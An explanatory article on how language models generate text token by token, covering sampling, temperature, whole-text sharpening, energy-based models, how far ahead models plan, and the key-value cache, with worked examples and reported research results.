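# How language models write long texts one token at a time, and how far ahead they plan

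## Generating text one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each symbol, or token, that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants write by running such a network repeatedly, adding one token each time. Yet the finished text can complete a rhyme, conclude an argument or return in its last line to something from the first. This raises the question of whether the network, while working on one word, already computes anything about much later words, and whether that affects the word it writes now. Researchers call any such computation lookahead. They call it planning when the network represents a later word internally, and that representation helps cause the word to appear and shapes the words before it.

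### From text to probabilities

The symbols are tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers. They all come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) to 201,088 for gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

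The network is usually a transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part lets a position collect information from other positions. It compares the position's "query" vector with the "key" vector at every position available to that position, computes a weight from how closely each pair matches, and returns the weighted sum of the corresponding "value" vectors. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. The vector at a position after a layer is called a hidden state. In the original transformer, the stack that produced the output had 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The larger gpt-oss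 model has 36 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

For text generation, attention has to be causal, meaning each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the match scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. (In gpt-oss, every other layer limits attention further, to a window of 128 tokens.) With causal attention, the hidden state at the fifth token contains nothing copied from the sixth, even during training, when the sixth token already exists. If that hidden state carries information about later text, the network must have computed it from the first five tokens.

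After the last layer the network turns the hidden state at the newest position into scores. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the score of a token $v$ as the inner product of two vectors, $z_v = \langle h, u_v \rangle$, where $h$ is that final hidden state and $u_v$ is a vector belonging to the token. The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. A function called softmax makes them positive and scales them to sum to one:

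$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(z_u)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Computing these probabilities once from the input tokens is called a forward pass. It outputs the full set of probabilities, and the surrounding software then picks a token from them in a separate step.

### The loop

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was". The probabilities below are invented, and every token not shown has probability zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

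| Forward pass | Text that the network reads | Probabilities for the next token | Token that the software picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The soup was | too 0.40, hot 0.35, cold 0.15, salty 0.10 | too |
| 2 | The soup was too | hot 0.50, salty 0.30, cold 0.20 | salty |
| 3 | The soup was too salty | full stop 0.60, for 0.25, to 0.15 | full stop |

After each pass, the software adds the chosen token to the text and uses the longer text as the input for the next pass. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. In practice, the software stores attention results for earlier positions in a key-value cache, so each new pass only does the computation for the newest token.

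In a fourth pass, the model would process "The soup was too salty." and might give most of the probability to a special end-of-sequence token. If the software picks that token, the completion ends. Otherwise the loop continues, up to a length limit, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods. Apart from that limit, nobody sets the length of an answer beforehand. The software chooses whether to stop in the same way it chooses words, because every pass also assigns a probability to stopping.

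### Greedy choice, sampling and temperature

The simplest way to pick a token is greedy choice, which always takes the most probable one. In the soup example, greedy choice would write "too" and then "hot", a pair with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. Suppose that a full stop has probability 0.90 after "The soup was hot". The pair "hot" and full stop then has a higher probability, 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, but greedy choice misses it because "hot" was only the second most probable token at the first step. Wang and colleagues call this the method's main drawback. Greedy text also tends to fall into repetitive loops, because each likely token, once written, becomes more likely to be written again.

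Random sampling instead picks each token with the probability the model gave it. Aboulalaâ compares it to cutting a line of length one into pieces, one per token, each as long as the token's probability, and throwing a dart at the line. "Too" has the longest piece, but six throws out of ten still land elsewhere. The dart represents a random number that contains no information about language and is drawn after the forward pass has finished, so nothing computed during the pass can depend on which token will be selected. Anything the network has computed about later words must therefore either be compatible with several possible next words or be overridden once the next pass reads the selected token.

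Temperature controls how far sampling departs from the greedy choice. The software divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax, which amounts to raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_T(v) \propto p(v)^{1/T}$$

With $T = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. With $T = 0.5$, the first row of the table becomes roughly 0.51, 0.39, 0.07 and 0.03, and with $T = 2$ it flattens to 0.33, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.16. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy choice.

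Adjusting the temperature still leaves every token some chance of being drawn. If the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them. Deployed systems therefore usually exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. The common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95.

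### A hundred tokens, a hundred choices

The probability of a whole text follows from the probabilities of its steps by the chain rule:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, not the temperature. The continuation in the table has probability 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.072, given the three words before it. The chain rule is exact for any distribution over sequences and any order of the tokens. As a result, sampling token by token at temperature 1, without truncating the tail, produces each whole text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Greedy choice, other temperatures and truncation produce tidier text but lose this property.

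Generating a hundred tokens therefore takes a hundred separate draws, and the model rarely picks the most likely token in all of them, even when that token is strongly favoured at each step. If the most likely token had probability 0.9 at every step, the model would pick it all hundred times in about one of every 38,000 attempts.

Once a token is in the text, the loop never revises it, and the next pass builds on it even if it was an unlikely choice. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) object in *Thinking into the Future* that next-token generation forces a model to "commit at every step", before it can explore several continuations. Some decoding methods relax this rule slightly. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. In speculative decoding, a procedure that needs less compute drafts several tokens, the full model checks them in parallel, and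 the software discards those that fail. Both methods revise only before the text is final. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole noisy sequence over many rounds, are an alternative to left-to-right writing, but *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), which argues for them, still describes the autoregressive scheme as the mainstream. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a recent Chinese model, describes autoregressive generation sped up with speculative decoding.

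A model can correct an error later in the text. After writing a wrong sum, it can write "no, that should be 42" in the next sentence, and both the error and the correction become input for later passes. Aboulalaâ's remark that a single implausible token "derails everything that follows" is therefore too strong as a general rule. Developers now count on such repairs. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) prints the instruction that switches on the model's most thorough reasoning mode. The instruction tells the model to write out every alternative it considered and every hypothesis it rejected, but it doesn't show how often the repairs succeed.

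### Training on the true text

Training uses the same product of probabilities. Developers adjust the network to give a high probability to each token that came next in existing text, by minimising the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over all positions. At every position the network reads the true preceding text, not its own guesses. This is called teacher forcing, which *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. If the training text is "The soup was too hot to eat" and the network favours "salty" after "too", it is penalised at that position, but its next prediction still follows "too hot". Because all the true tokens are available from the start and causal attention hides the later ones, a single forward pass can compute the predictions for every position at once. Generation has to go step by step, because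 the input to each step includes the token drawn in the previous one. Teacher forcing also creates a mismatch between training and use, since a network generating text reads its own tokens, including any mistakes, and one error can lead to the next. Later training stages can reduce this mismatch. DeepSeek-V4's developers, for example, had the model generate text and trained it to match the probabilities that specialist models gave for the next token at each point in that text.

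### Four meanings of "horizon"

"How far ahead a model looks" can refer to any of four quantities, and one of them can be large while another is small.

One way to measure how far ahead a model plans is to test how many tokens ahead later text can be predicted from its hidden states. Researchers train a probe, a small model that takes a hidden state and predicts, for example, the token three places further on. A probe can sometimes succeed just because the text follows a common pattern. After "The soup was too", a full stop two places later is a decent guess because many short sentences end that way. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe found.

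In the strict sense, a model's planning horizon is how far ahead a token or step can be and still influence the model's current choice. To establish it, experimenters must alter the model's internal representation of the later word and check whether the earlier words change too. Studies measure this distance in different units (tokens, reasoning steps, or steps along a path in a graph), so their results can't be compared directly.

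One forward pass can also work out only a limited number of dependent steps. Layers run one after another, so gpt-oss-120b does 36 rounds of computation between reading the text and returning the probabilities, whether the next token is easy or hard. Noci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a four-by-four Sudoku in which the first blank cell seems to allow either a 1 or a 3. A later blank can only be a 3, which forces the first to be a 1. To fill in the first cell correctly, the network has to make this inference before it writes anything. The limit is on steps of reasoning, which need not correspond to distance in the text. The next token may depend on ten steps of arithmetic, and the fifty after it on hardly any.

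Noci and colleagues treat this limit separately from one that comes from training. They argue that next-token training gives only a one-step signal and so biases models towards a narrow view of the future. This second limit concerns how far ahead models plan, and a deeper network would not by itself remove it.

The last quantity, and the one readers notice, is how long a text stays coherent. It can far exceed the others because every pass has access to the prompt and the text so far. DeepSeek-V4 can read up to one million tokens of context, but this does not guarantee coherence or planning over that distance. If a model writes a novel within such a context, the detective can keep the same name to the end because later passes can copy it from page one. The consistent name does not show whether any hidden state in the first chapter represented the murderer.

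## What a next-token probability says about later tokens

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound that follows, so the article depends on a noun that comes after it. Suppose four phrases can complete "At the firm she works as", each word is one token, and the phrases have these invented probabilities: "a bookkeeper" 0.35, "an accountant" 0.25, "an auditor" 0.20 and "an archivist" 0.20. The three phrases with "an" add up to 0.65, so a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly must give "an" 0.65 and "a" 0.35 before any noun is written. If "an archivist" became impossible and the other phrases kept their proportions, the right probability for "an" would drop to 0.56, even though the words before the article would be the same.

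### The sum over continuations

The same addition holds for every next-token probability. Let $c$ be the text so far, $v$ a candidate for the next token, and $f$ a possible continuation after $v$, up to the end of the text. Then

$$p(v \mid c) = \sum_f p(v, f \mid c)$$

where the sum runs over every continuation. A correct next-token probability thus already depends on all the later text that could follow.

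*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to convert probabilities of whole texts into probabilities of single tokens. Adding up the probabilities over every possible last token, then over the token before it, and so on back to the beginning, gives a total for every possible opening. The probability of a next token is the total for the opening that ends with it, divided by the total for the same opening without it. For "accountant" after "an", this is 0.25/0.65, or about 0.38. For "auditor" and "archivist", it is about 0.31 each.

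These divisions also explain why untruncated sampling at temperature 1 gives each whole text exactly its joint probability. In the product of the steps, every total appears once above a fraction line and once below the next one, so everything cancels except the last:

$$\frac{p(y_1)}{1} \times \frac{p(y_1, y_2)}{p(y_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{p(y_1, \dots, y_T)}{p(y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})} = p(y_1, \dots, y_T)$$

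In a thousand runs of the example, the software would write "an" about 650 times and follow it with "accountant" in about 250 of those runs. It does not have to choose "accountant" before the first draw. The 0.65 probability of "an" covers three possible nouns, and the software selects one of them in the second draw.

For real text, the sum has too many terms to compute one by one. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text will end in the word "love", which requires a sum over roughly $|V|^T$ texts, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a text of only ten tokens, the sum has about $10^{45}$ terms. A transformer computes its next-token probabilities in a few dozen layers, so it must use some other method.

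### Greedy choice and beam search

As in the soup example, greedy choice misses the most likely phrase, which is "a bookkeeper" at 0.35. It picks "an" at 0.65 and then "accountant", giving a phrase with probability 0.25. "An" beats "a" only because "auditor" and "archivist" add 0.40 to its probability, though greedy choice will never write either noun. The network's probabilities describe the texts that sampling at temperature 1 would produce, not the ones that greedy choice produces.

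In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026), the target is defined as the model's most probable complete sequence, which greedy choice can miss. Finding that sequence can be hard even when each next-token probability is quick to compute, because an improbable opening may have one very probable continuation.

Beam search is a partial remedy. With a width of two, the software keeps both "a" and "an" after the first step, extends each, compares the joint probabilities of the results and finds "a bookkeeper". It can still fail because it ranks unfinished texts by their probability so far. If two other openings had each been more probable than "a", a beam of width two would have dropped "a" before reaching "bookkeeper". The network computes the same probabilities for a given text in beam search as in greedy choice, so the improvement comes entirely from the software's search.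 A reader who sees only the finished phrase can't tell this search from planning inside the network.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Temperature also has different effects when applied to single tokens and to whole phrases. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The squares for the two articles are 0.1225 and 0.4225, so "a" falls from 0.35 to about 0.22. Applying the temperature to whole phrases instead gives squares of 0.1225, 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.04, which sum to 0.265, so "a" rises to about 0.46.

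| Phrase | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 on each token | Temperature 0.5 on whole phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bookkeeper | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| an accountant | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| an auditor | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| an archivist | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The per-token rule has made the likeliest phrase less likely than before, although a lower temperature is meant to favour it. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) calls this rule "myopic" and points out that even a temperature close to zero need not produce the likeliest text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, say that per-token sharpening is commonly mistaken for sharpening the probabilities of whole texts. Per-token sharpening adds up the probabilities of all the texts that could continue from a token and then raises the total to a power, while whole-text sharpening raises the probability of each complete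 text to that power before adding. With an exponent of 4, which Karan and Du used for reasoning tasks, "a" would have a probability of 0.08 under per-token sharpening and 0.68 under whole-text sharpening.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove that the two differ by one factor for each candidate token. With $\alpha$ as the exponent (2 for a temperature of 0.5),

$$p_{\text{whole}}(v \mid c) \propto p(v \mid c)^{\alpha}\, \zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_f p(f \mid c, v)^{\alpha}$$

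For $\alpha = 2$, the factor $\zeta(v)$ is the probability that two independent continuations of $v$ are identical. It is 1 after "a", because only "bookkeeper" can follow, and about 0.34 after "an". Multiplying the squared article probabilities by these factors gives 0.1225 for "a" and 0.1425 for "an", so the probability of "a" is $0.1225 / (0.1225 + 0.1425) \approx 0.46$. The factor is larger for tokens after which the rest of the text is more predictable. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states this result in terms of entropy. The two kinds of sharpening are the same at the last token of a text, because nothing follows it.

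Per-token sharpening uses only a token's total probability over all its continuations, while whole-text sharpening also depends on how that total is divided among them. Suppose a second model also gives "an" a probability of 0.65 but always follows it with "accountant". Per-token sharpening would still give "a" 0.22. Whole-text sharpening would now give "a" 0.22 too, down from 0.46 in the original model, because the probability of "an" is no longer split among several nouns.

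Raising the temperature of each token can also backfire, making the text less varied. At temperature 2, the probability of "a bookkeeper" rises to 0.42, and the entropy of the four phrases, a measure of how unpredictable they are, falls from 1.96 to 1.90 bits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) demonstrates this effect with a toy model that has only two symbols.

*Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) describes local and global forms of truncation too. Suppose the software keeps only the two most likely tokens at each step and drops "archivist", which is tied with another noun for second place after "an". Local rescaling, the usual method, leaves "an" at 0.65 even though "archivist" can no longer follow it. Global rescaling removes "an archivist" and shares its probability among the remaining phrases, lowering "an" to 0.56.

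The network is the same in all these cases, so how strongly later words influence the article depends partly on the decoding rule. Anyone who infers planning from finished text needs to know which rule produced it.

### Results from whole-text sampling

Exact whole-text sharpening would require summing over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which makes random changes to a draft and accepts or rejects each one. The software writes a block of up to 192 tokens at low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far, discards everything from there on and has the model write a new ending. It scores each version by raising its probability to the fourth power and correcting for how readily the procedure proposes it. The new version replaces the old one if it scores at least as high. Otherwise, it does so with a probability equal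 to its score divided by the old one's. After ten attempts, the software adds the next block.

Karan and Du tested this on three small models, without further training. The tests were competition mathematics (MATH500), short programming problems (HumanEval) and advanced science questions (GPQA). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature on each token | Whole-text sharpening |
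|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 |
| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 |

Whole-text sharpening scored higher than low-temperature sampling in all nine rows of the table. Karan and Du emphasise its gains over ordinary sampling, such as 25.2 points on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but lowering the temperature on each token gives 19.4 of those points. The remaining 5.8 are a better estimate of what the model gains when the choice of a token takes account of the separate continuations that could follow it. Across the table, this gain ranges from 1.5 to 14.7 points. Karan and Du estimate that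 the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as normal on MATH500.

Newer methods are faster. Ji and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ directly. For each of the most promising next tokens, they have the model write several continuations and calculate the estimate from the probabilities of those continuations. They report latency more than ten times lower than the Monte Carlo method's. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many candidate texts in parallel. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the Monte Carlo method and matched or exceeded its accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

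The gains don't carry over to every setting. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the method scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling and slightly below the 11.1% of greedy choice. On 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.75%, against 9.58% for standard sampling and 13.33% for greedy choice. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled.

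In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight responses to each problem and took the most common answer. Using sharpened samples instead of ordinary ones lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points. Whole-text sharpening takes later tokens into account, but it favors more probable texts even when they are wrong. In the bookkeeper example, suppose the four phrases are lines of reasoning, and the three with "an" reach the correct answer while "a bookkeeper" reaches a wrong one. The correct answer has a probability of 0.65 under ordinary sampling but only 0.32 with an exponent of 4, so the wrong answer tends to win the vote.

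### Next-token models as energy-based models

An energy-based model assigns one score to each complete text and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax over all texts. Blondel and colleagues write the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as $R(x, y)$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp R(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp R(x, y')}$$

The energy is $-R$, so likely texts have low energy. $R$ can also be a reward, and a common form of reward training would ideally produce a distribution of this kind. Blondel and colleagues prove that energy-based and next-token models are equally powerful when there is no limit on the functions that compute the scores, even though an energy-based model scores the text as a whole and has no natural order of writing. Earlier, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, had described next-token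 models as a subclass of energy-based ones and said the wider class had greater expressive power.

The proof starts by splitting $R$ into a reward $r(s_t, y_t)$ for each token, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response so far. This loses no generality, because one can always put the entire score on the last token. Now consider the choice of $y_t$. Its probability is proportional to the total of $\exp R$ over all texts that begin with $s_t$ followed by $y_t$. The rewards of tokens already in the text are the same for every candidate and cancel. What remains is $\exp r(s_t, y_t)$ multiplied by a sum over possible futures. Taking the logarithm gives the score of the token:

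$$q(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + V(s_t \oplus y_t), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{y} \exp q(s, y)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the token is added to the end of the text, and $V$ is zero once the text has ended. A softmax over $q$ gives exactly the next-token probabilities of the energy-based model. Each token's score is its own reward plus the value of the possible continuations after it. Since each $V$ depends on the scores one step later, the values must be calculated backwards from the end of the text. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this recursion the soft Bellman equation.

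Suppose the four phrases in the example have rewards of log 35, log 25, log 20 and log 20, all given at the noun. After "a", the value of the future, $V$, is log 35, or about 3.56. After "an", it is log(25 + 20 + 20) = log 65, or about 4.17. The softmax of these two numbers gives 0.35 and 0.65. The articles have no reward of their own, so the preference for "an" comes entirely from $V$. A whole-text temperature of 0.5 doubles the rewards before $V$ is computed, while a per-token temperature of 0.5 doubles $q$ afterwards, when $V$ has already merged the three nouns that follow "an" into one number.

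Blondel and colleagues also prove that ordinary next-token training with teacher forcing has the same minimum as training an energy-based model on whole texts. A model that reaches this minimum has the correct $V$ built into its scores, even though nobody computed it explicitly. Computing it explicitly is impractical for long texts, because converting an energy-based model into a next-token model takes work that grows exponentially with the length of the text. The reverse conversion takes work proportional to the length.

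The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum length. Its strongest assumption is that training takes place "in function space", meaning that the model can adjust the score of each token in each possible context independently. It also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss over the true distribution of texts.

For real networks, Blondel and colleagues show that if no token score is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions (the average difference in log-probability) is at most $2T\varepsilon$ for texts of up to $T$ tokens. With an error of 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20, which would still allow the probabilities of a typical text to differ by a factor of almost 500 million. The true gap may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't guarantee much for long texts. A causal transformer can in principle achieve any given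 $\varepsilon$, but the construction needs vectors whose size grows with the vocabulary.

Blondel and colleagues tested whether the two kinds of training are equivalent, using synthetic models small enough to sum over every possible text. A causal transformer and an energy-based transformer that could read the whole text converged to the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. This confirms the theorem where its assumptions nearly hold, but it does not show how well a large model approximates $V$. The researchers describe the difficulty as a "dual task", in which the network must model both a token's immediate score and the value of all possible futures, using only the text before that token.

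The equivalence is also limited in what it can prove about a network, because the split between reward and future value isn't unique. For example, we can give "a" a reward of log 0.35, "an" a reward of log 0.65, and each noun a reward equal to the logarithm of its probability after its article. The noun probabilities after each article sum to 1, so $V$ is now zero after both, and the model still writes the same phrases with the same probabilities. Nobody can tell from the probabilities alone whether a network evaluated the futures of "a" and "an" or only learned how common each article is at this point.

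Blondel and colleagues' theorem fixes the scores of a perfect model but not how the model computes them. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, read it as showing that next-token training is in effect training to plan whole sequences. That is too strong if planning means that the network represents a later word and uses it. But they note that studies of working models mostly find short-range planning.

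### What a finite network can do instead of the sum

A network can learn the 0.65 without computing anything about nouns. Of a thousand training sentences that begin like the example, about 650 continue with "an", and the training loss at that position is lowest when the network gives "an" a probability of 0.65. Each sentence supplies one continuation, and training averages over them, so the network doesn't have to compute the sum. When it later writes "an", it may be using only a learned frequency.

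But most contexts are new, so the network has to generalise. For example, after "She looks after the firm's old letters and deeds, and works there as", a network could represent the word "archivist" and derive "an" from it. Or it could have learned that mentions of old documents make "an" more likely before a job title, without representing any particular job. Both routes can give "an" the same probability. Experimenters can distinguish them only by intervening on the hidden states, and they have done so with "a" and "an".

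Parshakova and colleagues studied a requirement on whole texts that a network can meet without representing any complete future. They generated random strings of 30 binary digits and kept only those that contained a certain pattern, such as 1000101000101. They trained a next-digit model on these strings in the ordinary way, used it to build an energy-based model with an explicit feature for the pattern, and trained a second next-digit model to match the energy-based model. With 500 training strings, the second model produced the pattern about 280 times as often as the first. With 20,000 strings, the two produced it almost equally often, so the first model had learned the requirement from ordinary next-digit training alone.

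The correct probability of a digit in these strings does depend on the future. If no part of the 13-digit pattern is under way after 17 digits, the remaining 13 must be the whole pattern. But a network can get every probability right by tracking how much of the pattern the string has completed and how many digits are left. These two facts about the past determine $V$, so the network doesn't need to represent any possible ending of the string.

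Other texts offer no such shortcut. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that state a large number and then its two prime factors. A program that can write the parts in any order can simply choose two primes and multiply them. A next-token model has to write the product first, and would then have to factor it to give correct probabilities for the first digit of a factor. Almost every term in the sum over continuations is zero, and the few nonzero terms are hard to find. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, the output of any efficient next-token model is almost completely different from the correct distribution for large enough numbers. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result about filtering a model's texts with a quick yes-or-no test. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, in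 some cases no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the set of texts that pass the test.

These constructions are artificial, and *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (Du, Mei and Eisner, 2023) says the same of similar hard cases. It describes two ways for a predictor to account for the future in ordinary text. The predictor can plan explicitly when it chooses a token, which takes time, or it can use a trained network that stores the results planning would have given, which takes parameters and training data. Du, Mei and Eisner combined the two in a transformer that reads several sampled continuations before it predicts the next token. One test used strings of binary digits that were more probable the more conditions of a logical formula they satisfied. An ordinary three-layer transformer had a loss of 0.489 per token, and a five-layer one had 0.476. A model with three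 ordinary layers and one that read the sampled continuations also reached 0.476. On some of their tasks, however, the improvement seemed to come from the extra computation, and the model appeared to make no use of the continuations' content.

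## What the key-value cache carries forward

What a network computes about a later word matters only if a later forward pass can use it. Each pass of an ordinary transformer draws on the text so far, including the token the software just picked, and on the key-value cache, which holds the attention keys and values of earlier positions.

### One token passing through a layer

Suppose the text was "The soup was too" and the software has just drawn "salty". The next pass looks up the vector for "salty" and sends it through the layers. In each layer, the network rescales the hidden state at this position and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It then compares the query with the keys of all positions up to this one and mixes their values. For the newest position $t$ and keys of $d$ numbers each,

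$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. The model reads the keys and values of "The", "soup", "was" and "too" from the cache and computes the fifth pair from "salty". If the five scores before the softmax were 0, 2, 0, 1 and 1, the weights would be about 0.07, 0.50, 0.07, 0.18 and 0.18, so half of the mixture $o_t$ would come from "soup".

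A layer usually does this several times in parallel with separate matrices, and each copy is an attention head. The network combines the outputs of the heads, adds them to the hidden state of "salty" and runs the sum through the feed-forward part. The next layer repeats the procedure with its own matrices and part of the cache. By the end of the pass, every layer has added keys and values for "salty" to the cache. The software doesn't keep the queries, because later positions don't use them.

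### Work saved and memory used

The network can process a whole prompt in one forward pass, as it does with training text. This pass fills the cache, and the probabilities at the last prompt position give the first new token. After that, every pass processes a single position.

To write a 100-token answer to a 20-token prompt, a model without a cache would process 20 positions in the first forward pass, 21 in the second, and so on up to 119 in the hundredth, for a total of 6,950. With a cache, it processes 20 positions in the first pass and one in each of the other 99, for a total of 119. The hundredth new token needs no processing unless the text continues. Both methods take 100 forward passes.

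Even with a cache, each new token takes more computation than the last, because its query must be compared with every stored key. In the example, one attention head makes 7,140 comparisons with a cache and 286,650 without. The cache can reduce time by much less than it reduces comparisons, because hardware processes many positions in parallel. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) timed six small models as they generated 30 tokens. Generation took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache.

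The price is memory. For each token, the cache takes up

$$2 \times L \times n_{\text{kv}} \times d \times b \ \text{bytes}$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{kv}}$ is the number of heads that have their own keys and values, $d$ is again the length of a key, and $b$ is the number of bytes per stored number. Qasim and colleagues work this out for Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, 4 such heads and keys of 256 numbers, stored in 2 bytes each. The result is 139,264 bytes per token, or 136 KB. The 119 positions above would need about 17 MB, and a text of 100,000 tokens would need about 14 GB. In practice Gemma can manage with less, because 29 of its layers attend only to a window of recent tokens and the software can discard their older entries.

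### The cache as a function of the text

The text determines everything in the key-value cache, provided that the weights stay fixed and every layer can attend to all earlier tokens. Pakniyat (2026) proves this layer by layer in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*. Adding a token to a text doesn't change the input vectors of the earlier tokens. In the first layer, causal attention gives the new token zero weight at all earlier positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately, so the earlier hidden states stay the same. The second layer therefore receives the same earlier states, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. A cached key is therefore exactly the key that the network would compute if it processed the whole text again.

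The cache saves work but adds no information. Qasim and colleagues tested this by having six models, with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens with greedy decoding, once with the cache and once by reprocessing the whole text at every step. Each model produced the same tokens both ways. The test was short, but the proof gives a strong reason to expect this result.

In a second experiment, they gave one of the models a question about the language spoken in France and replaced its hidden states after one layer with those it had computed for a question about the capital of Australia. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the probabilities it gave for the Australian question. The rest of the computation depends only on the hidden states, so replacing them all has the same effect as changing the question.

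Qasim and colleagues also propose storing one hidden state per token, 5 KB for Gemma, and recomputing the keys and values of all layers from it when needed. That saving is doubtful because the keys in layer 20 are computed from the hidden state after layer 19. To get them from a vector stored at the bottom of the network, the model would have to run those 19 layers again, with attention to all earlier positions. Storing the input to each of the 34 layers would avoid this but would take 170 KB per token, more than the cache itself. Their recomputation also failed on longer tests with Gemma, whose windowed layers need special handling. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, the same as guessing.

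### Rounding differences

The equality holds for exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the 16-bit formats that most models use, $(a + b) + c$ can differ slightly from $a + (b + c)$, and hardware may add the same numbers in a different order when it uses a cache. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generation with and without a cache on 600 maths problems for each of three models. About 1% of tokens changed in a 16-bit format and none in a 32-bit one.

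In their headline result, the text with the cache differed from the text without it in all 31,500 pairs of 16-bit runs. But the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities was above 10 in those runs and about 0.1 in the controlled test. Rounding does not readily explain a hundredfold gap, and Qasim and colleagues found identical texts in a 16-bit format, so the 1% figure is more believable.

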